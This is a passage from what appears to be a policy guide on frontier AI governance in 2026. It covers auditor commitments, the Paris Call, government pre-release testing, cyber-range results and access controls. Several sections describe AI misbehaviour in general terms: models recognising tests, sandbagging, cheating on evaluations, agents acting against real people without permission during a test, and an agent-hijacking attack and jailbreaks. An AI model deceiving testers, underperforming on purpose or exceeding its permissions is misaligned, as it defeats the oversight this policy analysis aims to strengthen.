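| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Who judges whether the minimum is high enough |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet as a committee and check compliance | Whether anyone outside learns what it concludes |

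The dates are an improvement. Before 3 December, a company that had done nothing could say it was still working on the accord, whereas from 1 January it will either have an auditor or not. But of the five, only the roadmap includes a promise to announce anything. A company could hire its auditor on time without publishing the auditor's name, and the public would have to rely on the company or the White House for confirmation.

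The order of the deadlines is also odd. The companies are to hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards, so they may settle what an audit covers before the standards exist. The board committees are supposed to review compliance by the day the standards are due. Few, if any, audits will be finished by then, so the committees will have to rely mostly on what the companies' own staff tell them.

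The areas the controls must cover have become less clear since September. The White House's statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, refers to monitoring the alignment of models "around critical areas". Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that nobody has defined these areas. Faisal and The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) both report that the companies also owe roadmaps on cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of December. Neither article mentions a roadmap on chemical threats, which the September text named.

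Some press reports make the dates sound stricter than they are. The News International refers to "firm deadlines" and says the companies must hold the board meeting, but the White House wrote only that they "will aim to" hold it. Semafor's original report, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), accurately called the deadlines official and the accord nonbinding. The companies made the promises publicly and voluntarily, and the accord has no penalty for missing a date.

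Faisal also reports that the task force and the companies will now communicate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. If so, the government will deal with one organisation instead of six, which makes it easier to agree on standards. But the forum is a poor channel for evidence that a company has broken a promise, because the companies fund and run it. Drafters should keep a way for each company and each auditor to report directly to the government.

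### The Paris Call

The Paris Call of 9 November is much broader than the White House accord but less exact. Its first signatories were the leaders of six countries, including Canada and France, and ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also lists four civil society organisations: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French research institute Ifri.

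The call remains open to new signatories. A list the Dutch government published on 10 November adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, raising the number of G7 countries from two to four. Germany, Italy and the United States are not on it. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, is no longer listed, and no explanation is given. This could be a clerical error or a change of mind.

The United States did not sign the call, though Macron wrote afterwards that he had obtained commitments from everyone. Stanciuc reported that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, took part in the discussions. China, Google and Meta had not signed by the next day either, according to *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Scott, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that have signed both the accord and the call. Google and Meta have promised to hire auditors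 but have not joined the Paris promise on shutting models down, while Microsoft has done the reverse.

The signatories made three commitments.

The shared evaluation framework will focus on the misuse of models for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on the risk of losing control of a model. The signatories also agreed to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository for them.

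A publication promise is easy to check once the format exists. However, the signatories set no date for the format and did not settle who decides which findings are sensitive. If developers decide, they are most likely to hold back the most worrying results, sometimes with good reason. An AI institute could decide instead, after seeing all the findings.

**Responsibility and accountability.** The call's signatories promised "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. This promise depends on standards that may not exist. If a country's authorities have not set or recognised any, a company there has nothing to comply with. It is also unclear whose standards apply when an American company sells a model in Canada.

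Developers also committed to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They will support evaluation by qualified outsiders, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". These qualifications allow a company that admits few evaluators today to keep admitting few.

The promise on shutting models down is better. Developers committed to implement fail-safe mechanisms for operations within their control, including during training and internal use. The action is concrete, and the promise also covers models the company has not released. But it lacks a date and proof that the mechanism works. A drafter could supply both by requiring a drill twice a year, in which the company halts a training run and an internal deployment while an observer from an AI institute records how long each takes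 to stop.

Other passages use softer verbs that do not oblige anyone to act. Developers "acknowledge" the risk that people will remove a model's safeguards, including by abliteration (altering a model's internal workings so it stops refusing requests). They "recognize" the importance of internal risk management and of reporting lines that protect their researchers, although they did commit to work on a clear governance structure. Governments "recognize the need" for laws that settle who is responsible for large-scale damage.

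**Information sharing, reporting and early warning.** The signatories declared that rapid alert systems are essential to stop failures from spreading. They want to classify incidents in the same way and to share timely information about serious cyber incidents, failures to control AI, and other "material precursor signals of serious harm". Companies would share this information with other companies, governments with other governments, and the two groups with each other.

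In this part of the text, the parties only recognise the value of stronger reporting arrangements and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, although the heading describes them as "committed". The firm promise here comes from governments, which committed to offer secure and confidential channels for whistleblowers, including employees, to raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of legal or professional retaliation. Anyone can check whether a government has opened such a channel, but the call sets no date for this either.

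Stanciuc's report points out that the call has no shared risk limits. The signatories could therefore run the same tests on the same model, get the same alarming result and disagree about whether the developer may release it. A common framework should eventually include such limits, but governments that accept different levels of risk will find them harder to agree on than test methods.

### References and official copies

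Besides the work of earlier summits, the call's preamble cites a UN Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September and a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". It gives no author or date for this document and does not describe what it asks for. A reader cannot tell whether it is an appeal by scientists, a proposal by governments or something else, or whether its supporters want a ban, a licence or better testing. This matters little here because the signatories mention the document only as background. The same kind of reference would cause a dispute in a clause that created duties, so a drafter should give the title, author and date of any document that the parties rely on, or attach a copy.

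Official copies of the call also differ. In the versions published by the Netherlands and the Élysée, the signatories want immediate results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management "and verification". The Canadian version lacks the words "and verification". Verification makes promises checkable because it means gathering evidence, beyond a company's own word, that the company has kept a commitment. The difference may be an editing mistake, and the passage creates no duty. But an agreement should name one authentic text, with a version number if the parties expect to revise it.

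### Redrafting the auditor clause

The accord's clause on auditors is a good one to practise on because six companies have to act on it by the end of December. In September, each promised to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". In December, the White House described the task as hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety". These are different jobs, because checking whether a company's controls work means examining the company, while monitoring a model's safety could mean only running tests on the model.

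Suppose a company wants to satisfy this clause while doing as little as possible. On 31 December it signs a contract with a consultancy that helped design the company's controls and gets a third of its income from the company. The contract covers a chatbot that has been on sale for a year, but not the stronger model the company's engineers use every day. The consultants read the company's policies and interview employees that managers chose.

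The consultants then ask whether the controls are operating as intended, but the company decides what the controls are meant to do. If it built a filter to catch only the crudest requests for help with a weapon, and the filter does that, the consultants can truthfully report that it works as intended, even though a patient user can get past it in an afternoon. Their report has no due date and goes to a board committee, which files it. The company has complied with the wording of the clause, but nobody outside it has learned anything about its safety.

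A version that closes these gaps could read:

1. By 31 December 2026, the Company will appoint an external auditor. Within ten working days it will publish the auditor's name and the scope of the contract.
2. The auditor must own no shares in the Company, must earn less than 5% of its income from the Company, and must not have helped to design the Company's controls in the past three years. The AI institute will confirm that the auditor's team has the skills for the work.
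3. The audit will cover every model that the Company trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and every model that performs as well as these on the institute's tests. It will cover each model from the first day that anyone in the Company uses it.
4. The auditor will assess whether the Company's controls on cyber, biological and chemical risks, and on unauthorised access by models, meet the standards in Annex A. It will also test whether those controls would have stopped the incidents in Annex B. Only the institute may change the annexes.
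5. The auditor will choose which records, systems and staff to examine, and may interview staff without their managers.
6. By 30 June 2027, and every six months after that, the auditor will send its full report to the board committee and the institute on the same day. Within 30 days the Company will publish a summary that the auditor has approved, leaving out only details that would help an attacker.
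7. The Company will fix each serious fault within 90 days of the report, and the auditor will confirm the repair to the institute.
8. If the Company dismisses the auditor or misses any date in this clause, it will announce this within five working days. It will release no new model covered by paragraph 3 until a qualified auditor is in place and the overdue work is complete.

The figures are examples for negotiators to change. The 10²⁶ computing threshold comes from California's SB 53, so companies already must track it, and the alternative based on test results covers models that reach the same ability with less computing. Annex A prevents the company from defining success. Annex B adds a measure of results because controls that meet a written standard but would have missed last summer's break-ins are inadequate. Sending the report to both recipients on the same day prevents the company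 from softening it first.

Paragraph 8's ban on new releases would not be enforceable in a voluntary text. It would still help, because model releases are public and anyone could see that a company had released one while its audit was overdue. A drafter could use almost the same words in a purchase contract, replacing "will" with "shall".

Companies could reasonably object that the clause is much longer than the original, and that a text this demanding might have attracted three signatures instead of six. Precise public promises also create legal risk, because a consumer authority can more easily prove that a company broke a specific promise than a vague one. This risk probably explains some of the vagueness in the accord and the Paris Call. There may also be too few qualified auditors without financial ties to the industry, in which case a 5% limit would leave some companies with nobody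 to hire. Negotiators could start with a higher limit and lower it over two or three years.

Companies may also concentrate on whatever the clause measures and neglect the rest. With an annex of past incidents, for example, they may defend well against those failures but poorly against new ones. The institute can reduce this problem, though not remove it, by revising the annex regularly. An auditor who can choose what to examine reduces it further.

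If the companies would accept only two changes to the original, the most useful would be adding a due date for the report and a recipient outside the company. An AI institute that received a poor audit in June could see that the scope was too narrow or that the auditor lacked independence, and could press for better terms. Under the current accord, the institute might never learn of these flaws.

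## Testing models before release

An AI institute can read audits of a company's procedures and also test the company's model, then compare its results with the auditors' findings. Pre-deployment testing is meant to show which dangerous tasks a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Companies also test their own models, but unlike government testers, they stand to gain from a launch.

Two government bodies do most of the testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the US Department of Commerce. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. By late 2025, AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that CAISI had completed more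 than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

### How a government test works

Testing starts with an agreement on how to protect each side's secrets. The company is sharing a product that its rivals would like to examine, and the government may hold classified knowledge about pathogens or military networks. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part. The agreement should also specify who may see the test questions, because a company that sees them may train its next model on them, even by accident, which would make high scores unreliable.

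The company next supplies a version of the model. Developers often keep training until shortly before launch, so it matters which version the testers get. An earlier version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed one of AISI's simulated attacks in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version completed it in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. An agreement can require the company to identify the version it supplies and to send any later version that does much better on the company's own tests.

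Testers may have a model for only days or weeks before its release. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI had a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra for its hardest hacking test from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI published the model's system card, which describes its abilities and risks, on 17 November. Four days is enough for automated tests run in parallel, but it is very little time for specialists who have to judge whether a model's laboratory instructions would work, or who want to try many ways around its safeguards.

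The simplest tests are sets of questions that a computer can grade. To measure hacking ability, testers add small puzzles in which the model must break into a program and retrieve hidden text. They also use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model must carry out a whole attack. In other tests, they attack the model's safeguards by looking for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what it should refuse. AISI's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 included puzzles, ranges and a safeguard assessment, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

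The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI considers hacking skills increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. Every new general-purpose frontier model therefore needs testing for these skills, even if its developer did not train or intend it for hacking.

The tests themselves can be dangerous. In 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission during one of its routine cyber evaluations. It has since tightened the security of its test environment. A testing agreement should specify how the institute will contain the model and who pays if containment fails.

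After the tests, the institute reports to the company, which can fix the problems and ask for a retest. For example, in 2025 CAISI's testers found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent. The attack, which worked about half the time, could have let an outsider control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The testers had early access to the product but found the flaws after its release, so some users were exposed before the fix.

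AISI also tested the safeguards against biological misuse in the same product and in GPT-5. OpenAI says AISI submitted more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and that it responded with engineering changes and better-trained filters. They repeated this process several times. Repeated rounds are more useful than a single retest, because a hasty fix may block the reported attack but not a close variant. OpenAI now also checks whether jailbreaks found in earlier rounds still work on its newer models.

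The institute decides what to publish. AISI's public report on GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 1 December, two weeks after the system card. Hospitals and banks that were choosing a model in those two weeks had only OpenAI's own account to rely on. An agreement could require a short public summary on launch day and the details once they are no longer useful to attackers.

### What testers miss with less access

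| What the company provides | What testers can learn | What they still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries, as a customer would send them | How the public version responds | What the model could do for someone who got past its refusals |
| The model with its safeguards removed | How good it is at dangerous tasks | Why it succeeded or failed, and whether it was performing at its best |
| A view of the model's written reasoning | Signs of cheating, or that the model recognised a test | The company's own results, its training methods and any stronger model in its laboratory |
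| Internal documents and interviews with staff | Whether the company's account fits the test results | Anything nobody wrote down or mentioned |

Testers gain the most from access to a model without its safeguards. When a model refuses an ordinary customer's question about nerve agents, nobody can tell whether it could have answered. Testers need to find out because somebody may later jailbreak the model, or steal it and remove its safeguards. They also need the version with safeguards to test how well those safeguards work.

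NIST reports that developers "frequently" provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards, which implies that they sometimes do not. Its announcement does not mention access to the models' reasoning or the companies' internal documents. OpenAI gave AISI more than this for the work on biological misuse in 2025. It supplied unreleased versions of its safeguards, some with individual protections switched off, and showed testers the reasoning of the automated monitor that checks for misuse. This let testers see which protection had stopped an attack and look for a way around it.

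### The December 2026 cyber test

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes AISI's most recent large test, which it ran with the safeguards removed. The test used Zero Energy, a cyber range that simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI had deliberately left a weak route for models to find in an earlier range, The Last Ones. It left none in Zero Energy, so a model had to find its own way in.

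*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the range, which AISI spent five months designing, building and securing. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. The network had separate zones for corporate systems, management and research. Internal traffic was encrypted or signed, and software monitored each machine for attacks. Each model started on a computer connected to the network but had no login. Its only instruction was to recover the scrambled password of the research zone's chief administrator.

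| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every run | – | – |

A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated fault. The fastest success, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. People had spent five months building the range, and some news reports contrasted that with the model's five hours. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it. Nobody has reported how long human attackers would need to pass it.

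The models got in by forming hypotheses about the network, running experiments, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI found this striking and had not seen it in its earlier ranges.

The result has several limits:

- **Safeguards.** AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the test does not show what a member of the public could do with ChatGPT. OpenAI told *The Guardian* that it launched the model with tighter safeguards than the version AISI tested.
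- **Defenders.** The range had automated protection but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. A fifteen-hour attack gives a competent team many chances to do so.
- **Starting position.** A mistake in the setup of a router let the models pass off their connections as coming from inside the network. They could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones, as if an attacker already had a foothold.
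- **Realism.** The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. AISI had also switched off a Windows protection for login secrets because it worked badly on simulated machines.

Some of these limits may make the models look less capable than they are. A small network leaves less to search but also offers fewer ways in, and better tools or a human guide could have improved the results. According to Thesis9, AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling".

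The router error matters most for interpreting the result. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability "Critical", its highest level, if the model meets either of two criteria. One is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, from start to finish, given only a general goal. AISI says its results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. The results are strong evidence about what happens after an attacker gets a foothold, which criminals often obtain with a stolen password or a fraudulent email, but weaker evidence that the models could break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

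AISI disclosed the error and the other limits in its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Companies and governments will sometimes want to hide a mistake like this, so a testing agreement should require the institute to publish known faults in its methods.

### Why the number of runs matters

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run at Zero Energy. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of runs, because a model can fail several times and then succeed.

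Suppose a model fails ten independent attempts. If its true chance of success on each attempt is *p*, the probability of ten failures in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. The highest value of *p* compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes that probability 5%:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

A model that succeeds at a task about once in four attempts would still fail all ten test runs about one time in twenty. A criminal with such a model could keep trying until it succeeded. More test runs lower the highest success rate that a model could plausibly have after failing all of them.

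| Failures, with no success | Highest true success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

Testers can miss a dangerous capability if they run too few attempts. The Last Ones is a simulated 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In its first result on the test, Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate was 30%, a tester who stopped after three attempts would have had a 34% chance of seeing only failures, and might have reported that the model could not do it.

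By the same arithmetic, twelve successes in twelve attempts at Zero Energy imply, with 95% confidence, that the true success rate under the same conditions is at least 78%.

Running a test 299 times at $168 per run would cost about $50,000, and failed runs may cost more than successful ones because the model keeps working until its budget runs out. A government can afford to spend this much on each of a few important tests but not on each of hundreds of small ones. AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that keeps a test running where the result is uncertain and stops it where the estimate is already precise.

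The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent. If every run has the same bad instructions or too small a budget, a hundred failures are weak evidence of what the model could do under better conditions. AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, a larger budget or different prompting. Any report that a model failed should therefore include the number of runs, the budget for each and the help the model had.

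### When a model recognises a test

A model may also fail every run for reasons unrelated to its ability. Tests often differ from ordinary use in ways a model can detect, such as invented company names or an isolated network. In one experiment, AISI put an AI agent called OpenClaw in a closed test environment and tried to hide from it where it was running. The agent still identified AISI by name, worked out who was operating it and reconstructed some of the institute's recent research.

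A model that recognises a test can mislead testers in two ways. It may follow the rules during the test and break them in ordinary use, so it looks safer than it is. It may also do badly on purpose at a dangerous task, which researchers call sandbagging. Training could unintentionally produce sandbagging, for example if developers restricted or retrained earlier versions that scored high on such tasks. The 26% limit assumes independent attempts, so it does not apply if the model failed all ten on purpose.

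Cheating usually makes a model look more capable than it is. For instance, a model might find a stored answer instead of breaking into the system it was supposed to attack. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The institute can remove successes achieved by cheating from the score by reading the records of each run, but this requires time and access.

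Sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose, is harder to catch. In an AISI exercise, one team trained some of five models to sandbag, and another team tried ten methods of identifying them but could not do so reliably. Methods based only on a model's answers failed when the model convincingly imitated a weaker one, and methods based on its internal workings raised too many false alarms. Some extra training on the task often brought out a model's hidden ability, but testers need the company's permission to do this.

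Testers can sometimes tell from a model's written reasoning that it has detected a test. However, a model may detect a test without writing this down, and training could teach it to leave such statements out. Testers therefore also need to compare the model's behaviour in tests with records of its real use, which only the company has.

### Which agreements are in force

| Institute | Company | Agreement |
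|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Anthropic and OpenAI | Announced in August 2024, later renegotiated |
| CAISI | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Announced on 5 May 2026 |
| AISI | Anthropic and OpenAI | Voluntary collaborations, which AISI called ongoing in September 2025 |
| AISI | Google DeepMind | Partnership extended by a research memorandum in December 2025 |
| AISI | Microsoft | Collaboration announced on 5 May 2026 |

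The first two American agreements date from the Biden administration, and MeriTalk reports that CAISI renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's announcement only outlines the terms. CAISI may evaluate models before and after release and do related research with the companies, and the two sides share information so that companies can improve their products voluntarily. Microsoft's agreement with AISI covers tests of safeguards and high-risk abilities, and research into how society can withstand the effects of AI. Meta, which signed the White House accord, is in none of these announcements.

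Neither AISI nor CAISI has the legal power to delay a release, and both need companies' permission to test models, although CAISI is part of a more powerful government. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework in which developers can give the US government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the order expressly rules out using the section that sets up the framework to create a compulsory licence.

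The arrangement may be stricter in practice than in its text. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls it a "de facto" licensing system. In June, the US government used its export powers to force two Anthropic models offline, so a company would take a real risk by launching a model over CAISI's objections. But companies and the public can only guess where the limits are. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, or by mid-October, when Conner wrote.

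Jain, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, asked in CIO Dive whether the government would try to block a model or insist on a fix if a test found a national security risk. A testing agreement should answer this in advance, at least by specifying who receives a bad result and how soon the company must respond. Otherwise, a company cannot plan, and officials can treat two similar models differently for political reasons.

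CAISI, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has also lost some of its independence. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. By then the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Other governments can therefore learn little from it and rely more on AISI, whose access to American models turned out to be fragile.

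### The dispute over British access

In September 2026 Anthropic did not give AISI its new Mythos 5.1 model, saying that the model was available only to a group of American organisations. The likely reason emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them (recounted in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

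A senior American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models "because they're American companies". The official said this was the policy for every new frontier model.

The security argument has some force, because Mythos had already shown how vulnerable government networks were. However, AISI belongs to a close ally and is the best-funded government testing body of its kind, according to Bloomberg, so keeping it out excludes some of the people most likely to find a problem. Even a short wait can leave AISI no time to test a model before release. If the American review takes 30 days and the company launches on day 31, British testers will first see the model when everyone else does.

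The White House reversed course within about two weeks. On 11 October *The Telegraph* reported that American developers could again share unreleased models with AISI. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, attributes the change to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, and writes that it covers Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Representatives of Trump, Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release a month later, which suggests that the report was right, at least about OpenAI.

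Butcher describes the September message as an order, while Politico calls it a request. Anthropic appears to have complied. AISI had a working relationship with Anthropic, but the arrangement was voluntary, so AISI had no power to compel the company.

No contract with Anthropic would have removed this risk, but the two governments could settle the matter by agreeing that both institutes start testing on the same day, or that the American one starts a fixed number of days earlier. Britain could also ask each company to tell AISI within two days if any government asks it to withhold a model. AISI would then at least know which models it had not tested, and could say so publicly.

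### Shared test methods

Starting tests on the same day helps most when institutes trust each other's results. The American and British institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access, findings and staff. By the end of that year, they had jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. A developer saves time if two governments accept the same test, and a smaller country can rely on the result without building its own laboratory.

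Testing by several institutes works only if they measure the same thing in the same way. AISI has found that raising the limit on how much computing power an AI agent can use changes its measured ability and how fast the field seems to advance. Institutes that set different limits could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model. They may also disagree about how many failed runs are enough to call a model safe.

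The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links the institutes of several countries, works on these details. Its members ran a joint exercise on AI agents in July 2025, covering fraud, hacking and leaks of sensitive information. They met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue documenting good practice. AISI has made its testing software, Inspect, free for anyone to use. In 2026 it agreed to work more closely with Australia and Germany. The shared evaluation framework promised in the Paris Call could use these methods instead of new ones.

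Institutes can also cooperate on models that no agreement covers. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found it less capable at hacking than the leading closed American models. Testers don't need the developer's permission to test an open model like this one, but by the time they can download it, criminals can too, and nobody can recall the copies.

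## Deciding who may use the most capable models

When a company keeps a model on its own servers, it decides who may run it and can change its mind later. In a staged release, the company gives a new model first to users it has vetted, such as the people who defend a bank's network, and opens it to others weeks or months later. This gives the first users time to repair their systems before criminals have an equally good tool.

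This works better for hacking than for some other dangers. Defenders can often fix a software flaw within weeks, but no health service could protect a population against a new pathogen in that time. Refusing every risky request also does more harm in cybersecurity, because defenders, like attackers, start by looking for flaws.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, after deciding that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting flaws to release publicly. Anthropic (2026) named eleven other organisations at the launch, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used free software. About 50 organisations made up the first group. Each had to meet security requirements before receiving the model for defensive work, according to Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure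 operators in 15 countries* (2026).

By May these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, as The Free Press Journal reports. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. But attackers can still use these flaws until they are fixed, and Anthropic acknowledges that checking, disclosing and patching flaws is now the bottleneck. A government that joins such a programme should ask how many serious flaws the partners have fixed, and how fast.

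Access to the Mythos models, and to a public version called Fable, later widened, stopped and widened again.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use the models |
|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations get Mythos Preview |
| Early June | About 150 more organisations join |
| 9 June | The public gets Fable 5; a few Glasswing partners get Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Nobody can use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 |
| 26 June | The US government approves Mythos 5 for some American organisations |
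| 1 July | The public gets Fable 5 back |
| 21 August | Mythos 5 becomes available in Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws |
| 6 October | Security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access, which include Mythos 5.1 |

### Setting the terms of access

Glasswing started with companies whose software or networks many others rely on. OpenAI admitted far more people to its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. In April, *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* (Tarre, 2026) reported that the programme was growing to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. A small group is easier to supervise, but it tends to leave out the hospitals and water companies that have old systems and few security staff. A government can use an agreement to reserve places for them.

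Companies check individuals and organisations differently. OpenAI introduced automated identity checks for individuals in February, while businesses apply through their OpenAI contact. OpenAI says its current programme, Daybreak, also considers the risks, the intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen security more widely. An identity check doesn't reveal what someone plans to do, and a thief can steal an honest engineer's account. It would help to require proof that applicants own the systems they want to examine or have permission to test them.

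Vetted users usually get a version with weaker safeguards. For instance, GPT-5.4-Cyber refuses less security work than the standard model and can analyse compiled software without its source code, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026). In Daybreak, an administrator has to enable the weaker safeguards for a user or project, and the user then switches them on for a particular request in OpenAI's coding app. The terms should list exactly which safeguards the company relaxes, so that a programme for network defenders does not also loosen the rules on pathogens.

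Companies can use logs to catch misuse that the entry checks missed. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study and stop jailbreaks, and says this policy has caused real difficulties with customers. According to Botcrawl, OpenAI may limit access to its more permissive models for customers who want it to keep no data. Customers are understandably reluctant, because a defender's logs can show where its network is vulnerable. A ministry should settle how long the company keeps the logs, where it keeps them and who may read them, including whether officials of the company's own government may.

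Access to a model can widen on a fixed date or once a condition is met. Anthropic released Fable 5 nine weeks after announcing Glasswing, once it had safeguards it considered strong enough. In the month before the release, it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on those safeguards. An agreement could instead widen access once partners have fixed an agreed share of serious flaws, or once freely available models can do the same things, since restriction then protects very little.

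Companies normally reserve the right to suspend individual users, and in June 2026 the US government showed that it could in effect suspend all users.

### The order of 12 June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Fable 5 has classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so someone who gets slightly past them should still not reach anything dangerous.

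Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the government's letter arrived at 5.21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The letter ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by the law firm Spencer Fane.

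The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find several software flaws. In one case, it wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, gave a broader reason in the letter. He feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks. "It wasn't based on a phone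 call," he said when asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House (S&P Global, 2026).

On the published evidence, the Amazon technique was a weak reason to withdraw a model from hundreds of millions of people. The harm that a worse jailbreak might do was a stronger reason. Anthropic itself thinks somebody will probably find a universal jailbreak one day, a method that unlocks a whole class of harmful abilities. The company had also spent two months publicly warning about the dangers of its Mythos models. Uljan Sharka, the head of the Italian company Domyn, did not blame Trump for the order. The National quoted him as saying that American officials "were pushed and forced to take action".

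### Whether using a model counts as an export

The letter was an "is informed" notice, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department has used these notices fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls this one's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national anywhere.

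The department cited two authorities, and neither fits well. One is a regulation (15 CFR 744.22) on military intelligence users from a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. It is hard to see how that rule applies to civilians elsewhere, such as a nurse in Toronto. The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act (50 USC 4817) that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

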